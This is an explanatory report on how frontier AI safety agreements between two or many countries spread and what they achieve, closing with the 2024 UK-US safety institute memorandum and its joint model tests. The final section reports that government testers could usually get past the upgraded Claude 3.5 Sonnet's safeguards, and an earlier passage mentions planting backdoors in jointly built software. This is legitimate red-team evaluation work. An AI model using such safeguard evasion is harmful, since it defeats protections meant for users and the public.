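# Bilateral and multilateral approaches to frontier AI safety: whether agreements between countries spread and what they achieve

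## Two-country agreements, multi-country forums and what counts as spread

Governments cooperate on the safety of the most capable AI systems in two main ways. They sign agreements in pairs, as Britain and the United States did for their AI safety institutes in April 2024, and they meet in forums of many countries, the best known being the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. For every such arrangement, we can ask whether other countries later adopted what its members had agreed, and what changed because of it. Answering these questions requires first defining what counts as adoption and what counts as change.

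### Frontier AI and the bodies that test it

In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with narrower systems that have comparably harmful capabilities. Because the most advanced models keep changing, an agreement about "frontier AI" covers different systems each year without anyone amending it.

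The governments at Bletchley worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cyber security and biotechnology. They called many of the risks "inherently international in nature" without explaining why. One reason is that a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others. Someone in a second country can then use it to attack a ministry or a hospital in a third, whose government will often have no authority over the company. The worry has grown since. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in a November 2026 letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would suffice for substantially more capable systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

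That institute is one of several AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain's has since replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. In autumn 2024, Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* listed seven countries with one: Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France. It also noted that the institutes were not regulators. The American institute arranged its work with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI through memoranda. Two years later, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking AI companies to be transparent rather than ordering them to, and he offered them the British institute's help with independent evaluation. An agreement between two institutes therefore links bodies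 that have considerable expertise but little power to compel anyone.

### Number of parties and legal force

A bilateral agreement is an arrangement between two governments or their agencies. For multilateral agreements, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses a classic definition by the political scientist John Ruggie, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under "generalized" principles that set out proper conduct for a whole class of actions. Under this definition, three governments that strike a bargain for their own convenience have not created a multilateral institution.

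Small-group, or minilateral, agreements among a few chosen countries fall between two-country agreements and multi-country forums. They can form inside a larger forum. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met AI companies to discuss testing the next generation of models together (UK government, 2023). China had joined the wider declaration but is not listed among those leaders.

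The number of parties to an agreement does not indicate its legal force, although people often confuse the two. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, of 12 November 2026, ministers "committed to explore" collaboration in several areas, which is about the weakest commitment a two-country text can make. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) described the statement as nonbinding and reported that the two sides aim to follow it with a memorandum of understanding. Even a memorandum normally only states what its parties intend. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of the British-American memorandum, lists what the institutes "intend to" do.

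The number of countries a text covers does not by itself determine how legally binding it is. The Bletchley Declaration imposes no more legal duty than these two-country documents do, but the Council of Europe's convention on AI binds every state that ratifies it. Natorski describes the European Union's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries, as the first international legally binding regulation of AI.

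### Four tests of spread

Political scientists call spread "diffusion". The usual definition comes from *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), the opening article of a symposium on the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy. Under this definition, diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Gilardi (2016) judged that political scientists had reached a consensus on this concept.

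Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, restrict the term "diffusion" to a process of "uncoordinated interdependence", not an outcome. When 28 countries and the European Union endorse one text at a summit, they are coordinating, so their endorsements don't yet count as spread, however many there are.

For a particular agreement, the idea comes down to four tests:

- The later country adopts the same content, and not merely another document about AI.
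- It does so after the original agreement.
- Someone can trace a link between the two, through borrowed wording, officials who worked on both, or a reason that the adopter gave.
- The adopter acts on what it adopted.

The requirement to act is stricter than the usual definition of diffusion, but without it, counting ratifications can make a treaty look more successful than it was. Simmons and colleagues cite research by David Strang and Patricia Chang on international labour treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries.

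New Zealand is an easy case for judging whether an agreement has spread. It joined the Bletchley commitment on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and the link is clear because it joined the same text. Its accession does not show whether it then did anything differently.

The Norwegian statement is harder to classify. Like the British-American memorandum, it plans for the countries to share knowledge about testing and risks, and it came more than two and a half years later. But the ministers presented it as an extension of a British-Norwegian partnership of December 2024, and Britain is a party to both the statement and the memorandum. Britain and the United States had also announced in 2024 that they would seek "similar collaborations with other countries". If one government uses the same template with several partners, the number of agreements rises quickly, but the number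 of governments that took up the idea unprompted may not. An agreement between two countries that had no part in the original would be much better evidence of spread.

### Why a second country might follow the first

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms: competition, coercion, learning and emulation (often called imitation). Bilateral investment treaties, in which governments promise legal protection to each other's investors, are a convenient example because they are two-country agreements. The 2006 article summarises work by Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons on why so many developing countries signed these treaties.

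Competition was probably the strongest cause. A developing country was much more likely to sign when its main rivals for trade and investment had done so. Fear that capital would go elsewhere was reason enough, whatever the country thought of the treaties. For AI, competition could lead a government to set up a respected testing body to attract developers, or to loosen its rules because a neighbour had loosened its own. Evidence that an AI policy spread would therefore not show that it made anyone safer.

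Coercion occurs when a powerful state or organisation changes the incentives that a weaker one faces. Countries that drew on the resources of the International Monetary Fund were more likely to sign investment treaties, which may reflect pressure from the Fund. To demonstrate coercion, a researcher has to name the powerful actor, show that it wanted the policy and identify how it exerted influence. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber described a gentler form, in which Mexico liberalised after the United States and Canada had formed a free trade area that left it worse off if it stayed outside. This form may be the most relevant to agreements between AI powers, because two countries could change a third's policy without persuading it of anything.

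Learning occurs when another country's experience changes a government's beliefs about what works. For example, more countries signed investment treaties in the years when those treaties were most strongly associated with inflows of foreign investment. Simmons and colleagues stress that governments can draw the wrong conclusion from what happened abroad, and that they tend to look at a few conspicuous successes. Learning from AI safety agreements is also difficult because their best result would be an accident that does not happen, which leaves very little to observe.

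Governments turn to emulation when they cannot tell which policy is better. They copy countries they regard as peers or leaders, or they accept what a community of experts presents as proper for a modern state. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons looked for emulation of investment treaties among countries that shared a region, language or colonial history, and found none. Emulation might be more common in AI safety, where results are hard to measure and governments rely heavily on expert advice, but this is conjecture.

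The boundaries are blurred in practice. Simmons and colleagues concede that a government that copies its most successful neighbour after a hasty look at the evidence is somewhere between learning and emulation.

### Separate reactions to the same event

Whenever several countries adopt similar policies, they may be responding separately to the same problem rather than influencing each other. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) quotes the standard illustration, from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in the street all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins because they are reacting to the rain, not to each other.

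Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, call this "spurious diffusion", and a simple model of theirs makes the difference precise. A government compares its old policy with a new one. Each has a payoff *U*, which combines votes with the government's own preferences, and a degree of effectiveness between 0 and 1: *m* for the old policy and *n* for the new. Finding and introducing the new policy costs *C*, and the reform succeeds with probability *p*. The government attempts the change if

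*n* × *U*(new) − *m* × *U*(old) > *C* / *p*

In real diffusion, other countries' choices alter the terms on the left. Good results abroad raise the estimate of *n*, while threats and rewards change the payoffs. In spurious diffusion, the cause is an outside pressure, which might lower *m* in many countries at once, so that each government crosses the threshold on its own. The two patterns can look the same. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) compared a model in which governments learn from each other with one in which they learn only from their own experience. The two were so similar that they concluded much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

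OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was an obvious common trigger for AI policy. According to Brookings, governments in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China all stepped up their work on the safety of such systems after the release. Britain and the United States then announced their safety institutes in the same month, November 2023. The timing is little help in working out which governments followed others, or whether any did.

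The institutes founded later are better evidence of spread. Braun and Gilardi point out that governments acting independently will arrive at similar solutions only if the problem has something like one rational answer. There were several rational responses to alarm about chatbots. The European Union added new obligations to its AI Act, and Chinese regulators issued rules on content and training data. A handful of other countries chose a testing body without regulatory powers and gave it much the same name, which suggests that they had been looking at the existing institutes. However, some of this was coordinated, because governments agreed at the Seoul summit of May 2024 to create or expand such institutes. An institute founded to keep that promise does not count as uncoordinated spread.

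Both explanations are usually partly true. Researchers who test for diffusion commonly find that domestic conditions matter too, which is why Braun and Gilardi object to treating independent choice as just a null hypothesis.

### A ladder of achievement

An agreement can be judged by what it achieved as well as by whether it spread. Achievements can be roughly ranked. At the lowest level, officials meet. At the next, they agree on a shared text, and above that they share information they would otherwise have withheld. At the fourth level, their institutes jointly test the same model and compare methods and results. At the highest, developers or states change their conduct.

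Announcements tend to make an agreement sound more substantial than its text does. In *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the UK's AI Safety Institute presented the 2024 memorandum as a "landmark agreement" to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. According to the memorandum's summary, however, the two institutes intended to carry out at least one joint test, on a model that was already publicly accessible. Signing the memorandum gave them a shared text, and later evidence is needed to show that they achieved more than that.

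The same caution applies to promises about conduct. At Seoul, 16 technology companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy models that exceed their own risk thresholds. A company would have changed its conduct if it held back a model for exceeding those thresholds, but not if it merely signed. A company that does hold a model back may have done so because of domestic law or fear for its reputation rather than the Seoul promise, so the problem of separate causes applies here too.

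The ladder measures how far cooperation went, but not how much it was worth. A joint test may be easy for close allies, while a single frank meeting can be hard for two rivals to arrange.

### The main cases by date

- **November 2023:** 28 countries and the European Union agree on the Bletchley Declaration.
- **April 2024:** Britain and the United States sign a memorandum on cooperation between their AI safety institutes.
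- **May 2024:** In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union commit themselves to an international network of institutes.
- **September 2024:** The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature, and the United Nations General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact.
- **November 2024:** The network of institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- **February 2025:** The summit series continues in Paris.
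- **February 2026:** The series reaches New Delhi.
- **May and September 2026:** Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and Washington; their agreements, as listed in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, include better communication on AI risks.
- **13 October 2026:** Britain and Canada commit to sharing information on frontier AI risks in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).
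- **9 November 2026:** Governments and seven companies back a French appeal for independent assessments, which remains open to new supporters according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).
- **12 November 2026:** Britain and Norway issue their statement of intent.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the US Treasury Secretary's account.
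- **30 November 2026:** Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies.

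## The arguments for few parties and for many

Economists studying pollution and political scientists studying trade were asking how many countries an agreement should include long before frontier AI existed, and people who write about AI agreements borrow heavily from both. Some of the borrowed arguments rely on assumptions that may not hold for AI, such as that all members must accept the same duties.

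### Bargaining speed and the number of deals

Two governments can usually reach an agreement faster than thirty. Each extra party brings more interests to reconcile, and under a consensus rule any one of them can delay the rest. The think tank Chatham House warns that United Nations talks on AI may sink to the lowest common denominator for this reason. Others have already made the same criticism of the Global Digital Compact. Delay is a particular problem in AI, because negotiators who take three years may end up regulating models that nobody uses any more.

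Bilateral negotiations face delays too. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, cite work by the economist Bård Harstad in which governments delay revealing what they want in the hope of better terms. A single agreement that treats every member alike removes much of this incentive to delay.

The number of separate deals also grows faster than the number of countries. If every pair among *n* countries needed its own agreement, there would be *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements: 45 for ten countries, 406 for the 29 parties that agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, and 4,950 for 100 countries, a figure Thompson and Verdier give. They accept that one negotiation among 100 countries costs more than one between two, but the cost per pair falls as the number of countries rises.

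This count overstates the burden when one government acts as a hub. Britain would need only 28 agreements to have one with every other party to the declaration, but those agreements would create no obligations among the other 28 parties.

Large agreements can also give some members more than they need to join, an excess that Thompson and Verdier call the "member surplus". Suppose a founding country wants three others to join, and they need inducements worth 1, 2 and 9 (the numbers are invented). A uniform agreement has to offer all three what the most reluctant one needs, which comes to 27, while three tailored deals come to 12. But the uniform agreement takes one negotiation and the tailored deals take three. If each negotiation costs 5, the tailored deals are cheaper, at 27 against 32, but if each costs 10, the uniform agreement is cheaper, at 37 against 42.

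When both kinds of cost are high, they expect a founder to offer a shallow common agreement to the countries that need little persuasion, add two-country deals for the reluctant ones, and exclude those that would cost the most to include. This casts some doubt on the idea that governments must choose between bilateral and multilateral approaches.

### Secret test results and access to models

A government that tests an unreleased model may learn things that would help an attacker. It will share them only with a partner it trusts to keep them secret, and each additional recipient could leak them. So, the argument goes, the most useful cooperation will be between two governments.

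Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe several dangers of cooperation between rivals. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon draw on secret knowledge about such weapons, which a partner could learn. Safety research can also make models more capable. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers people prefer. A hostile partner could also plant a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

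These dangers are a reason to cooperate with allies, but not a reason to cooperate in pairs. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are rivals. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still work together on shared protocols and methods for verifying compliance with an agreement, because these areas carry less risk. But if a topic is safe enough for the two countries to discuss with each other, they could probably discuss it with twenty other governments too. Secrecy is therefore a weak argument for a bilateral US-China deal.

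Trust between two governments doesn't guarantee access to models either. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, through an export control order. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users. An institute abroad could work well with its American counterpart and still depend for access on a decision made elsewhere in the US government.

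### Two countries with most of the development

Frontier AI development takes place mostly in the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. If computing capacity is a fair guide to who can build frontier models, an agreement between these two governments could cover about nine-tenths of frontier development.

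Game theory also gives a reason to think that two parties can hold each other to an agreement more easily than many can. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all contributed. If the players expect to meet again, the threat of retaliation can keep them contributing. But the threat has to be credible, and punishing a cheat usually hurts the punishers too, so they may prefer to forgive and renegotiate. Barrett reports that once players can renegotiate, the standard result that patient players can sustain full cooperation no longer holds for three or more players.

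Even so, a deal between two powers may not last. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race between two states or blocs, either of which can abandon an agreement and restart the race. The side that leaves first improves its chance of winning but brings back the danger of a catastrophe. An agreement is therefore most stable if it gives the first defector only a small head start and greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe while it lasts. Both conditions depend on the agreement's terms, so having only two parties isn't enough to make it last.

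Chatham House doubts that the United States and China would sign anything enforceable. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has no incentive to bind them through a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. On this view, the two countries whose agreement would matter most are the least likely to reach an enforceable one, although that does not rule out weaker forms of cooperation.

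### Depth and breadth

Perhaps the best-known argument for small membership comes from the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they claimed that international institutions that start small tend to become deeper than those that start with many members.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning with an example. Eleven states discharge pollution into the same body of water. They are numbered from state 1, which wants the strictest limit, to state 11, which wants the loosest. The states that join an agreement vote on one limit for all members, and under majority rule the middle state's preferred limit wins. (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used a two-thirds majority, but the reasoning is the same.) If all eleven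 join, the middle state is state 6. If only states 1 to 5 join, it is state 3, so the limit is much stricter, but states 6 to 11 are under no limit at all.

Gilligan objects that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member faces the same limit. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, set different emission levels for different members. In his model, a proposer invites a list of countries and suggests a separate policy for each. If any of them refuses, someone else gets to make a proposal. A reluctant country can then join with light obligations while the others keep their heavy ones, so excluding it would only lose whatever it would have contributed.

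Whether this reply works for AI depends on the duty. No trade-off arises when duties can differ by country. For example, countries with large developers could promise to test models before release, while countries without any could promise to report incidents. But a common danger threshold above which no company may release a model is one policy for all countries, and the government most eager to protect its developers will try to raise it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument applies to agreements of this kind.

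Evidence from trade supports both sides. Gilligan notes that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the world's market economies, and that its founders excluded no country for being too protectionist. But Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, found that the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, did less to promote trade between members as membership grew. According to a conference version of the study, such a trade-off can appear later even if it was absent when the institution began. The later members may have had less trade to gain, so the finding does not prove that admitting them weakened the institution. It does suggest that the designers of a forum that decides by consensus should consider how it will work decades later as well as at the start.

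Barrett adds that a large, shallow agreement, in which every country does a little, can be the better choice when the total cost of solving a problem falls as more countries share the work. But he warns that full membership does not prove that free-riding has ended, because every member may still be doing too little.

### A game with ten countries

Free-riding is the main worry about small agreements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that countries gain when others restrict dangerous AI, but each would prefer to keep its own freedom to develop AI. Researchers usually study this problem using the approach in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so each member must find it worthwhile to stay in. Barrett's two models implied that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the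 resource.

A much simplified game of the same kind shows why, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements of AI risk. Ten equal countries each decide whether to adopt a safeguard. Each adoption lowers the adopter's payoff by 3.5 and raises every country's payoff, including the adopter's, by 1. A country acting alone would lose 2.5 overall, so none does. If *k* countries adopt the safeguard together, each of them gains *k* − 3.5, while each outsider gains *k*.

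| Countries in the agreement | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders | 65 |

A group of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they stop. The member that left then gets 0 instead of the 0.5 it would have had by staying. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes this as a carrot and a stick. A coalition rewards a country that joins by doing more. It punishes a country that leaves by doing less, which also hurts the remaining members.

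A fifth country has no reason to join, because it would get 1.5 as a member and already gets 4 as an outsider. No country has a reason to stay in a larger group either, since the other members would keep cooperating without it. So cooperation stops at four countries and a total of 26, although the total would be 65 if all ten took part.

In this game, lowering the cost of the safeguard raises the potential gain from cooperation but reduces the number of countries in a stable agreement. If the safeguard costs 9.5, it is worthwhile only when all ten countries adopt it, and full membership is stable, but the total gain is only 5. If it costs 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 85, but the stable group shrinks to two countries and the total gain is 17. Barrett describes the same tendency in the treaties he studies, where cooperation is often hardest when it has the most to offer, because deterring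 free-riding then requires penalties too harsh to be credible.

The game leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions make its predictions too pessimistic. The countries choose only once, so they cannot build a reputation or reciprocate each other's restraint. They also cannot pay each other to join, or make their effort depend on what others do. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* shows that promises to match other countries' emissions cuts can, in theory, raise both effort and welfare without heavy enforcement. A real safeguard may also protect the country that adopts it more than it protects others, in which case some governments would adopt it without an agreement.

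Other omissions make the game too optimistic. Its players know exactly what the safeguard is worth and can see who has adopted it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which participants had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Governments know very little about where that threshold might be for AI. A country can also sign an agreement and continue development in secret, which is impossible in the game.

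### Unequal countries, leakage and open models

The assumption that the ten countries are equal is clearly wrong for frontier AI. Researchers have adapted the theory to unequal countries. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), for example, applies one such version to space debris. When countries are unequal, which ones join matters more than how many.

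Suppose that two countries host 80 per cent of frontier development. If they agree on a safeguard, it covers 80 per cent of that work, which is far better than if four countries out of ten agreed. But the safeguard is costly, and developers may move to where it doesn't apply. If a quarter of the two countries' work goes abroad, coverage falls to 60 per cent, an effect economists call leakage. The work that moved is now in countries that promised nothing, and those countries have gained an industry by staying out.

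The remedy for leakage is to bring in the countries where the work moves, and there may be only a few of them. Leakage is therefore an argument for adding a third or a fifth member with large data centres, but a much weaker argument for a forum of 190 countries.

It is uncertain how much AI development would move elsewhere. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips, and that only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making those chips. A coalition that controlled the chips could stop developers from setting up elsewhere. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) implies that this control would work only temporarily, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

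Capabilities can also spread without any company moving, because some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download and alter. Abecassis and colleagues write that the best of these open-weight models trail the best closed models by only three months in certain capabilities, though elsewhere in the paper they say released open models lag by more than six months. On either figure, a deal that covers only closed models gives the world months of protection before people in countries that signed nothing can get similar capabilities. Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because they think security agencies will press developers to keep the most dangerous models closed.

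China's models are almost all open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, so in principle a US-China agreement could deal with much of this problem. But they advise the United States not to use safety talks to press China on open models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. If they are right, the easiest agreement for the two countries to reach would not cover open models, which are one of the main reasons its protection would weaken over time.

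### Getting outsiders to join

Treaties can make free-riding less attractive. The standard example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and threatens countries outside it with trade restrictions. Barrett notes that a sanction that works well never has to be used. He explains that leakage, normally a problem, helped make the threat believable. Members feared that production of the banned chemicals would move abroad, so restricting trade with outsiders was in their own interest. The protocol also paid poorer countries' compliance costs, which made the threat fairer.

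Several proposals for AI would give countries economic incentives to adopt safety standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme in which states could be certified only if they restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. It also suggests sharing AI resources with countries that are not at the frontier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that democracies make access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety standards. *Earth stewardship* summarises a related climate proposal by the economist William Nordhaus, in which members give each other trade benefits that outsiders can get only by adopting the same policies.

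In the ten-country game, a fifth country gains 2.5 by staying out. A penalty for staying out or a reward for joining would make joining the better choice if it were worth more than that, and the group could grow. But it is hard to make the threat of a penalty believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, concedes that powerful trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy, and recommends splitting a large problem into separate, linked agreements instead. For AI, members would also have to cut off their own companies' customers. If the United States or China stays out, a threat from all the other countries may not be enough to make it join.

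Some free-riding is also harmless. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises about an AI race, concludes that shared safety research is worth funding even if some states and companies use it without contributing. If an outsider copies a method that makes its models safer, everybody benefits. Penalties are needed for outsiders that host work the agreement restricts.

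### A voice for other countries, and changes of government

The case for many parties rests on fairness as well as effectiveness. People in countries without frontier developers will also suffer if a model helps someone attack a power grid or start an epidemic. If those who bear a risk should have a say in how others manage it, two governments have no right to settle the matter alone.

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports that the African Union insisted in 2022 that Africans should set out their own philosophy and policies for AI, and in 2024 called for global AI governance that reflects the perspectives of the Global South.

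Defenders of small agreements can answer that taking part in a large forum is worth little if the forum decides nothing. Turbov disputes that large forums are so ineffective. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that the bodies were converging on similar priorities, such as accountability and data protection, even where their methods differed. He argues that such agreement lasts longer than a negotiated deal because it comes from shared problems.

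That evidence is only moderately helpful here. The priorities he lists are mostly about the everyday use of AI, and a body can share a priority without acting on it. If the bodies reached the same conclusions separately, like Weber's people with umbrellas, their agreement doesn't count as spread. His example of the OECD's AI principles is more relevant. The OECD adopted them as non-binding principles in 2019, and by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline.

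An election can end a two-country agreement, because nothing is left if either country loses interest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a domestic example. A 2023 US order required companies building powerful models to share safety information with the government, and the requirement disappeared after a change of administration. An international understanding that rests on one president's policy is just as vulnerable to such a change.

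A forum of 29 members can continue with 28, but that is less reassuring when the one that leaves has three-quarters of the computing capacity. Chatham House notes that American withdrawals from bodies such as the World Health Organization have weakened international institutions, even though the other members stayed. Wide membership helps keep the meetings and staff in place and leaves room for a country to return, but it can't replace what that country was contributing.

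### Who recommends what

The political scientist David Victor argued that serious bargaining over climate change should begin among the few countries that matter most, and that others could join later. He and Robert Keohane also defended a loose set of overlapping institutions as more realistic than one comprehensive treaty. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) reaches a similar view about AI, using a mathematical model of how cooperation evolves. In the model, small, decentralised groups may sustain responsible research better than a universal set of principles, and voluntary membership may help cooperation spread. The paper acknowledges that these conclusions do not cover what the groups' rules should contain.

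People who want the United States and China to talk about AI disagree about what the talks should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander favour a regular exchange between technical experts in which neither side gives anything up. Each would explain how it tests for a short list of dangers, including cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, and would act on what it learned for its own reasons. They quote two people who want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would seek agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's, while the analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals ask too much of two governments that hardly trust each other. Their own exchange could grow into a wider network of officials, but they insist that it should never regulate anything.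 Because neither government would have to give anything up, the exchange would be easy to start and easy for others to copy, but it might change very little.

Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", to pool their computing power, researchers and data and build frontier models together. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Their main concern is dependence on foreign technology, and they do not dwell on a drawback for safety. If the plan succeeded, it would create a third centre of frontier development, and any later agreement would need that centre's consent too.

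Belfield wants global institutions but would start small. Countries would first regulate frontier training at home. Cooperation between allied AI safety institutes would then grow into an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would check that national rules met a common standard, and only countries that passed would be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Agreements with adversaries come near the end of his plan. He acknowledges the plan's main weakness, which is that it depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power.

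Chatham House is more pessimistic than any of them. It expects that lasting international rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become worse than cooperating.

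## The 2024 agreement between the British and American safety institutes

On 1 April 2024, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on testing advanced AI models. They signed it in Washington, according to Reuters' *US, Britain announce partnership on AI safety, testing* (2024), five months after their governments announced the two AI safety institutes. The two close allies reached agreement quickly, as one would expect from the case for small agreements. But they agreed on fairly little, and much of the testing that followed depended on companies that were not parties to the memorandum.

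### What the memorandum contained

The institutes planned a shared approach to evaluating models, with common methods, infrastructure and procedures. Besides the joint test on a public model, they planned to do technical research together and to "explore" exchanges of staff. The two governments would also work on international standards for safety testing while seeking similar partnerships with other countries. Donelan's statement to Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), called this an "interoperable" programme, which presumably means each institute should be able to use the other's methods and results.

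The joint test was the only commitment that outsiders could definitely check. Officials could keep the promise to explore staff exchanges by discussing them once. The promise to share information was broad, but the UK government summary of the memorandum limits it to what national laws, regulations and contracts allow. A company that gives an institute access to an unreleased model can set contractual conditions on who sees the results, and the memorandum gave the other institute no way to override them.

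The summary lists no legal duties, deadlines, consequences for failure or new powers over companies. These omissions made the agreement easy to start. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* said the agreement would take effect immediately, and Donelan informed Parliament two weeks after signing it.

### The joint tests of late 2024

At first the institutes shared results rather than testing together. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, reported that Anthropic had let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024, and that the American institute had received the results. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, took Anthropic's silence about the British testers' level of access as a sign that it was probably shallow, since Anthropic would have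 mentioned anything better. It warned that such testers could miss dangerous abilities that users, with far more time, would eventually find, a risk that applies to any short test.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported that the American institute had made its own agreements with the two companies. With those agreements in place, the British and American institutes tested two models before release later in 2024: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The memorandum had promised only a test of a model that was already public, so the institutes got better access than it required.

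The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, describes the methods in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The testers asked the model questions with known answers and set it tasks to complete with software tools in a virtual environment. Scientists watched the model work, and other specialists tried to get past its safeguards. The tests covered biology, cyber security, and software and AI development, as well as the safeguards.

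The institutes tested o1 in the same areas except safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Experts from the National Security Agency and three other US government bodies helped the American team.

The institutes also ran existing models, called reference models, for comparison. These are the main figures that NIST published:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model for o1 |
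|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber security challenges solved | American | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cyber tasks solved | British | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improvement of a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | American | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks solved | British | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks solved | British | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

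Neither model was far ahead of its predecessors overall. The clearest exception was cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model had solved. In biology, only the American institute published its findings. The upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on most sets of research questions, but with access to specialist biology software it sometimes did better than the experts. Both institutes could usually get past the safeguards in the version of Sonnet they tested, a weakness earlier research had also found in other AI systems.

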